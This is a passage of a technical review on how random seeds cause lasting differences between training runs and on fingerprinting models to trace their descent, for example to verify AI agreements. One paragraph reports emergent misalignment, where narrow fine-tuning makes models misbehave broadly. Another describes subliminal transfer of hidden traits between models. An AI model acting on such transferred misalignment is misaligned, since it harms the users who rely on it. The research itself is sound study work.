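In models with 160 million weights, copying a strong seed's tenth-layer representation into the worst seed raised the worst seed's score from 0.222 to 0.403. A control that held the weak model's representation close to its own starting point reached 0.256, so most of the gain came from the other model. Copying the second layer added nothing. At 410 million weights, Yang and Park copied two strong seeds into two weak ones at several depths and strengths. In layers 20 and 22 of 24, copying beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings,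 with every copied run scoring above every control run. Copying the outputs left the score close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, although the models ended up agreeing on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

Two details limit what the Pythia result can show. Yang and Park's first tests at 410 million weights used layers 8 and 12 and failed, and they found the successful settings by searching through deeper layers and weaker penalties. They also picked the strong seeds by their performance under a constrained form of fine-tuning that slows changes to the representation. One of the two strong seeds had scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range, so the copying did not transfer the advantage that a developer would see when fine-tuning in the ordinary way.

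The same thing happened in the artificial world, so how good a seed looks can depend on how its model is used afterwards. A recipient's gain followed the good model's score under constrained fine-tuning, not its ordinary score (correlation −0.21 in a test with 29 source models).

Yang and Park acknowledge that their main results come from a synthetic task and that nobody knows whether they hold for pretraining at scale. The task also makes results likely to depend heavily on the seed, because the network has to discover a two-dimensional map from character strings and the fine-tuning data contains no direct information about how the two regions fit together. Results vary less between seeds on ordinary benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, an added pretraining stage improved the downstream average of models with 3 billion weights by 1.9,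 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

Many developers start from one pretrained model, so the fine-tuning seed is the only one they choose. Its effect ranges from negligible to very large. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy averaged 92% with a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 4% of the questions. On three smaller or harder tasks, the standard deviation was between 12 and 18 points (reported as a variance, though the formula takes the square root), which suggests that some runs failed outright. The spread tended to be wider on tasks with less training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). *Fine-Tuning Pretrained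 Language Models* (2020) found that the seed mattered most on small datasets.

Running fine-tuning several times and keeping the best result is worthwhile only if the differences between runs are lasting traits rather than noise. In Jordan's paraphrase experiment with two sizes of BERT, the smaller model's top 15% of seeds on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set, so the selection mostly fit the validation set. Selection helped with the larger model, whose runs differed in lasting ways.

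*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a larger-scale example of a real difference between runs. Three runs of one recipe for teaching a language model to reason in Greek scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, more than the choice of test questions would explain. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but many of the weak run's failures evidently had a single cause. It left out the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points.

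All three runs nevertheless reasoned in Greek every time. Every reasoning example in the fine-tuning data was in Greek, so a different seed was unlikely to change this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* similarly found that fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case, but the score in the most extreme case was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that gap may come from random sampling of the answers.

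The effect can be less regular when the training data do not contain the behaviour. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with several seeds and found emergent misalignment consistently in only two. A single fine-tuning run that shows no misalignment is therefore weak evidence that the recipe is safe.

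Random sampling when a model generates answers adds variation that is not a lasting trait of the network. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran nine models with 20 sampling seeds each, without retraining them. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics test, where each problem is worth about 3 points. Comparisons of training runs need to average over this variation before attributing differences to the runs.

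### Predicting how a run will behave

A difference in score between seeds is mostly noise when training has converged at a suitable learning rate and the test inputs resemble the training data. It is more likely to be a lasting trait of the run when the inputs are unfamiliar, when fine-tuning is unstable, or when the model will be trained on a new task that depends on how its knowledge is organized. No single measurement predicts all three kinds of lasting difference.

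Test scores on familiar data are the weakest guide to how well a run will generalize later, since good and bad runs score alike. Among Yang and Park's 278 models, simple summaries of the representation's geometry did no better than pretraining loss, and none correlated with later generalization at more than 0.16 in either direction. A linear probe, trained before any fine-tuning to read the answer to the new task from the pretrained model's activations, did somewhat better. The 27 models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 good ones. But the probe's advantage over pretraining loss was not statistically significant, and building it requires knowing the later task.

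A short trial of the later training was more informative. Accuracy after the first 4% of fine-tuning already put the models in roughly the right order. Accuracy on familiar examples of the new task also became useful when Yang and Park limited how fast the representation could change. Under ordinary fine-tuning, nearly every model learned those examples (median accuracy 0.89), reshaping its representation if necessary. With the limit, models with a poor representation could no longer do this, and a cutoff of 0.70 separated the models that generalized from the rest almost completely (area under the curve 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The trial can be run without unfamiliar inputs, but Yang and Park reported the cutoff only for their artificial task.

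Early evidence suggests that activations can also forecast how fine-tuning affects safety. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) recorded a model's activations on the evaluation prompts before narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict its alignment scores afterwards. However, forecasting one model's scores on different prompts is easier than ranking seeds, and Jordan's results suggest that a run's behaviour on one kind of unfamiliar input does little to predict its behaviour on another. The most dependable way to measure a particular risk is still to test the finished network directly on relevant inputs, and to repeat the test after any further training.

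## Whether the remaining differences can identify a run

Two runs of one recipe can make different mistakes, and some of their differences last, such as the way each network arranges what it has learned. An inspector might use lasting differences to identify a run. That could mean any of these tasks:

- **Telling known runs apart.** The inspector has samples from several candidate models and wants to know which one wrote a new text.
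- **Linking a model to an earlier checkpoint.** The inspector has two models and wants to know whether one descends from the other.
- **Reading off the recipe.** The inspector has a model's behaviour and wants to know which data or settings produced it.

Linking a model to a checkpoint requires a run fingerprint, a measurable trait that a model shares with its own earlier or later versions but not with other independent runs. The other two tasks don't require one.

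### Attributing text to one of several runs

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier can tell which language model wrote a text. They gave each model the first 50 characters of a million web pages and had it generate up to 512 more tokens for each. They trained two classifiers on the generated texts. One used only how often each token occurs in a text, and the other was a pretrained transformer that processed the text in order.

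Six of the models were public, with 7 billion weights each, and came from different developers. Suzuki and colleagues trained the others on 100 billion tokens of the same educational web text. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier attributed correctly.

| What differed between the models | Chance | Token counts only | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, data and recipe (six public models) | 16.7 | 49.2 | 85.0 |
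| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights) | 33.3 | 39.0 | 55.6 |
| Learning rate | 33.3 | 39.4 | 49.4 |
| Weight decay | 33.3 | 37.9 | 43.0 |
| Seed (starting weights and data order) | 33.3 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Starting weights only | 33.3 | 38.0 | 39.9 |

The last four rows each compare three models with 1 billion weights. The three seeds had almost the same ability, scoring 52.2%, 51.4% and 52.0% on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday scenarios. Yet the classifier attributed their texts to the right seed with accuracy well above chance. Most of the signal was in word frequencies, since the transformer did only 1.6 points better than the token counts.

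An accuracy of 46.1% on single texts is of little use, but an inspector may have many texts from the same unknown run. The share of n independent texts that the classifier attributes correctly has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n. To separate 46.1% from 33.3% reliably, the inspector can put a cut-off halfway between them and ask for three standard errors on each side. The gap of 0.128 must then be at least six standard errors:

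6 × 0.5/√n ≤ 0.128, so n is about 550

With about 125 texts, 46.1% would be three standard errors above chance, but a cut-off there would miss the right run about half the time. If the runs differ only in their starting weights, the gap shrinks to 6.6 points and the inspector needs about 2,100 texts. For the six public models, about 20 texts would be enough.

These figures assume a classifier trained on texts from each candidate run. Suzuki and colleagues used up to a million training texts per model, and accuracy on the public models rose only with the logarithm of the number of texts. The classifier also has to choose among the runs it was trained on, so it would attribute every text from an unknown fourth run to one of the three. Because it might choose one of them more often than the others, a high share for one candidate doesn't prove that the candidate generated the texts.

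Longer training makes the runs harder to tell apart. Suzuki and colleagues trained more models on 1 trillion tokens and repeated the test at six points between 10 billion and 1 trillion. Accuracy fell during training, whether the runs differed only in data order or only in starting weights. This fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that runs with different seeds slowly reconverge late in training.

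Fine-tuning creates new differences. A classifier could distinguish three copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same instructions in different orders, 40.3% of the time. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three different pretrained models on the same data in the same order, it could distinguish them 40.8% of the time. Being able to tell two models apart therefore does not show that they came from separate pretraining runs.

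### Reading the recipe off a model's text

Some of the marks of the public models are easy to interpret. The tokens whose counts best identified Mistral were markdown headings, and those for Sarashina2, a Japanese and English model, included "XXXX", which often replaces telephone numbers and e-mail addresses in cleaned text. Suzuki and colleagues think these marks come from how each developer selected and processed the training data.

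*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to recognize which of several filtered web datasets a passage came from. The classifier was trained only on the datasets, not on text from any model, but it could often use a language model's output to identify which dataset the model had trained on. One of the models had 7 billion weights and had trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. An inspector using this method would need the candidate datasets but not samples from candidate models.

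Settings such as the learning rate are harder to infer. The three models in the weight decay comparison shared a seed, but their runs would have diverged even if weight decay had no consistent effect on text, because Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit was enough to send a run to a different outcome. The classifier also did worse on these models (43.0%) than on the three seeds (46.1%), so it may have distinguished individual runs without learning anything about weight decay.

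A fair test would be to train several seeds for each setting and check whether the classifier recognizes the setting in seeds it has not seen. The objection is much weaker for the public models, where 85.0% is far above what seeds alone produced.

### A bias from the starting weights

Linking a model to its own checkpoint requires something that training doesn't erase. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a bias already present in the starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, February 2026) explained where this bias comes from and tested SeedPrint, a method based on it.

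An untrained language model can favor particular tokens, and its random seed can affect which ones. Li and colleagues fed 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One token was the top prediction for 6.35% of the sequences with one seed, and a different token was the top prediction for 10.20% with another. Without any bias, each token would come first about 0.002% of the time. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-type model, where no token exceeded 0.09%.

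The feed-forward layers cause this. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to inputs that follow a standard normal distribution. Because ReLU never returns a negative number, a neuron's average output is about 0.40, and its average squared output is 0.5. Two inputs with a cosine similarity of zero therefore give outputs with a similarity of about 0.40² ÷ 0.5 = 0.32 (exactly 1/π). The next weight matrix sends the part that all these outputs share in one direction, which depends only on the random starting weights.

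Attention strengthens the effect, because averaging over many tokens cancels their differences and keeps what they share. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, a second feed-forward layer raises the similarity from 0.32 to 0.49, while averaging over 128 tokens raises it to 0.98. In a full untrained 12-layer model, the similarity between unrelated sequences was 0.46.

### How SeedPrint compares two models

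SeedPrint takes two models with the same number of neurons in the final hidden state, such as an early checkpoint and a suspected descendant. It works as follows:

1. Feed both models the same random vectors in place of text. Random vectors carry no meaning, so the responses depend less on what the models have learned about language.
2. Record each model's final hidden state, the last representation before the model computes its predictions. Training acts on this layer less directly than on the predictions themselves.
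3. Average the hidden states over all the inputs, and list the dimensions with the highest averages in each model.
4. Keep only the dimensions on both lists. Models with the same starting weights should have more of them in common.
5. For each remaining dimension, compute Kendall's rank correlation between the two models' values across the inputs.
6. Test whether these correlations are higher than those from two tables of independent random numbers that have gone through the same steps. If the p-value is below 0.01, count the models as related.

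Kendall's correlation checks whether two models rank each pair of inputs in the same order. Suppose one dimension has the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 in the first model and 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 in the second. The models agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. The correlations between real models and their starting weights are small, and the values for related and unrelated models overlap, so Li and colleagues use a statistical test on many dimensions.

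Taking the random tables through steps 3 to 5 matters because choosing dimensions on which both models score high could itself affect the correlations. Li and colleagues checked the approximation on about 2,500 pairs of untrained models with different seeds. The correlations followed a bell curve centred on zero.

### Results across seeds and after further training

Li and colleagues trained 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained one of these models further on children's stories or on computer code.

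| Models compared | Pairs | p-values (t-test) |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models with different seeds | 4 | 0.36 to 0.68 |
| An untrained model and its own trained version | 4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| An untrained model and the trained version of another seed | 4 | 0.035 to 0.43 |
| A trained model and its own continuation on stories or code | 2 | Effectively 0 |
| A trained model and another run's continuation on stories or code | 2 | 0.73 and 0.94 |

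SeedPrint was correct every time, even though all four trained models in the third row were trained on the same text in the same order. Results were consistent for a second type of model with a Qwen-like design. The ten comparisons between unrelated models produced no false alarms, but ten are too few to establish a low error rate. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still produce none in ten comparisons about 5% of the time. The nominal rate of 1% depends on the random tables being a good stand-in for unrelated trained models, which Li and colleagues checked mainly on untrained ones.

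Four older methods did worse, partly because of the cut-off. One of them, REEF, which scores two models by CKA, gave a higher score to an unrelated model trained on code (0.580) than to the descendant trained on code (0.557). Two methods that compare weights directly scored both true descendants above both unrelated models. Li and colleagues accepted only scores of at least 0.8 as a match, so they counted both methods as failing on code. A lower cut-off would have separated the descendants from the unrelated models, though four models are too few to choose a cut-off.

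The largest test used models with 7 billion weights that developers had made by training Llama 2 further on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens. SeedPrint linked all of them to Llama 2. The p-value for Code Llama, which had the most further training, was 0.002, much closer to the threshold than the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a model trained on 1.8 billion further tokens. Since every model tested came from Llama 2, the test could not measure the rate of false alarms at that size.

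It is also easier than linking a model to its random starting weights, because the descendants began with everything Llama 2 had learned. Tong and colleagues note that most earlier fingerprinting tests have the same limitation. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores for a comparison of weight matrices on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, in under 30 seconds per computation. The related pairs covered six kinds of post-training, so this is also the easier case.

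The evidence here that SeedPrint can do its hardest task, matching a finished model to its starting weights, comes only from small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what pretraining often uses. The inspector must also feed vectors directly into the model and read its hidden state, which in practice requires the weights or the developer's cooperation. Someone must also have kept the earlier checkpoint.

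### How fast networks forget where they started

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) give a reason to expect the trace to fade. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. If the finished network's accuracy depends on that scale, the network retains some information about its starting weights.

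With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on the scale, although every network fitted over 99.5% of its training pictures. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the pictures eliminated the gap.

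Even a network with two weights can keep a trace of its starting point after training. Suppose the network computes f(x) = a·b·x and is trained on the single example x = 1 with the correct answer 6. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, it changes a and b but not a² − b². A run that starts at a = 2 and b = 1 has a² − b² = 3 and ends at about a = 2.77 and b = 2.16. A run that starts at a = b = 1 ends with both weights at about 2.45. Both networks compute 6x, so their outputs are identical, but someone with the weights could tell which run started where.

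Weight decay erases the trace by shrinking both weights at every step. The value of a² − b² falls by a factor of e^(−2T), where T is the weight decay rate multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates used so far. About 15% of it remains at T = 0.94, and less than 0.01% at T = 4.7. In Das and colleagues' real networks, the gap in accuracy was still 17.4 points at T = 0.94 but below 1 point at T = 4.7. Because T depends on the learning rate and weight decay, the number of epochs is a poor guide to how much of the trace remains.

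Das and colleagues measured whether the scale of the starting weights affects accuracy, and they conclude that starting weights should not leave a lasting fingerprint under modern recipes. This seems to contradict SeedPrint, but Li and colleagues looked for a faint correlation between hidden states. A network's accuracy could stop depending on its starting weights while those weights still slightly affect which hidden dimensions respond most strongly.

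If weight decay and adaptive optimizers erase the starting weights from language models as they do from these classifiers, SeedPrint's signal should weaken over a long run as the accumulated learning rate and weight decay grow. An inspector could then expect the trained model to match a checkpoint from partway through training better than it matches the starting weights.

### Traits that pass only between relatives

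A shared starting point can also show up in how one model learns from another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences that did not mention the trait. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers often acquired the trait. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

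Shared starting weights explain why. If the teacher differs from the common start only by a small change d to its weights, its output on any input differs from the start's by g·d, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A student trained from the same start to copy this output with a squared-error loss moves its weights in proportion to (g·d)g. The component of that movement along d is proportional to (g·d)², which is never negative, so copying the teacher on any input moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to d.

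For example, suppose a trait depends only on a weight w₁, which is 0.1 higher in the teacher than at the common start. Near that start, the model's output on an unrelated input changes as 2w₁ + w₂, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. Training the student to copy that output raises both weights, w₁ twice as much as w₂, so the student gains some of the trait. In a model from another run, the output on the same input might change as −2w₁ + w₂. Training that model to raise its output by 0.2 would lower w₁, so it would lose some of the trait.

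In principle, an inspector could test whether a suspect model and a reference model started from the same weights by training the reference model on the suspect model's outputs and checking whether an unusual trait carries over. Transfer through data unrelated to the trait would be evidence that they did, but a lack of transfer would mean little, because the mathematical guarantee covers only a small training step near the starting weights.

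### Fingerprints that need only outputs

*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a trait visible in a model's pictures. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a prompt, and different noise normally gives different pictures. But for some prompts, the model produces almost the same picture whatever the noise. Huang and colleagues call this collapsed generation and associate it with training examples the model has memorized.

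To find out whether the seed alone determines which inputs collapse, they trained four diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe and different seeds. Each training picture had its own label, so that a model could be asked for that picture specifically. For each model they then did the following:

1. Rank the labels by how well the model had learned them, and keep the best-learned ones as candidates.
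2. Generate four pictures from each candidate label with different noise, and choose the four labels whose pictures vary least.
3. Request pictures for those four labels from all four models, and compare their variety with that of 50 ordinary labels.

Each set of labels produced clearly stronger collapse in its own model than in the other three. This is good evidence that the seed influences which examples a diffusion model memorizes. But Huang and colleagues made collapse more common by showing every model the same 500 pictures about ten times as often as the rest, which favoured the method. Four small models also can't show how often two large ones would collapse on the same prompts.

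For text-to-image models, the method needs as few as 16 requests, four for each of four prompts, and works through an ordinary interface. But the inspector needs prompts prepared in advance from the original model, so the owner has to cooperate.

### What this could verify in an AI agreement

An agreement between states or companies might limit the computing power of a training run and require developers to declare their large models. A developer might then declare a model as new and small when it actually continues an earlier, larger run. If inspectors have a checkpoint from the earlier run and can examine the new model's weights, SeedPrint or a comparison of weights could reveal the connection. Huang and colleagues propose that owners deposit their models' fingerprints with a trusted third party before release, and developers could deposit checkpoints in the same way.

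A match would be evidence of descent but not show how much computing power the developer used. SeedPrint gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴¹ for a Llama 2 descendant trained on 5 million further tokens and about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for one trained on 1.8 billion, so the strength of the match does not track the amount of training. Li and colleagues warn against interpreting differences between such tiny values. A developer could declare a checkpoint honestly, continue training beyond the limit, and still pass a test of descent.

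Fingerprints are also weak evidence about training data. A classifier can match a model's text to one of several known datasets, but it can't show that a developer left a particular dataset out. Showing that the model descends from a declared checkpoint would not settle this, since the developer could have trained it on any data afterwards. A failure to match the checkpoint's fingerprint is ambiguous, because the model could be an independent run or a descendant that has lost the fingerprint.

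Some kinds of change to a model remove its fingerprint more easily than others. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, tested a method for classifiers that uses inputs just across the boundary where the protected model changes its answer. Other runs have that boundary in different places, so they usually keep the original answer. Inputs closer to the boundary are more specific to one run, while inputs further away still work after more changes to the model.

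Yang and colleagues measured a fingerprint's success as the probability that a modified copy matches it better than an independently trained model does, where 0.5 is chance. For image classifiers, this probability was 1.000 after pruning and 0.979 after fine-tuning. It fell to 0.756 after distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the original's answers, and to 0.689 when distillation was combined with pruning. A distilled network inherits the original's behaviour but not its weights, so tests of descent that rely on inherited weights would probably fail as well.

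For larger generative models, most of the evidence concerns changes that developers make for ordinary reasons. Tong and colleagues report that SeedPrints survive weight changes and longer training, and Huang and colleagues report that their fingerprints survive fine-tuning, pruning, lower numerical precision and some deliberate attempts at evasion. Li and colleagues' main experiments test further training but not an opponent who knows the method and tries to defeat it. Anyone enforcing an agreement would have to assume such an opponent, so a fingerprint that survives ordinary fine-tuning is not yet a dependable way to enforce one.
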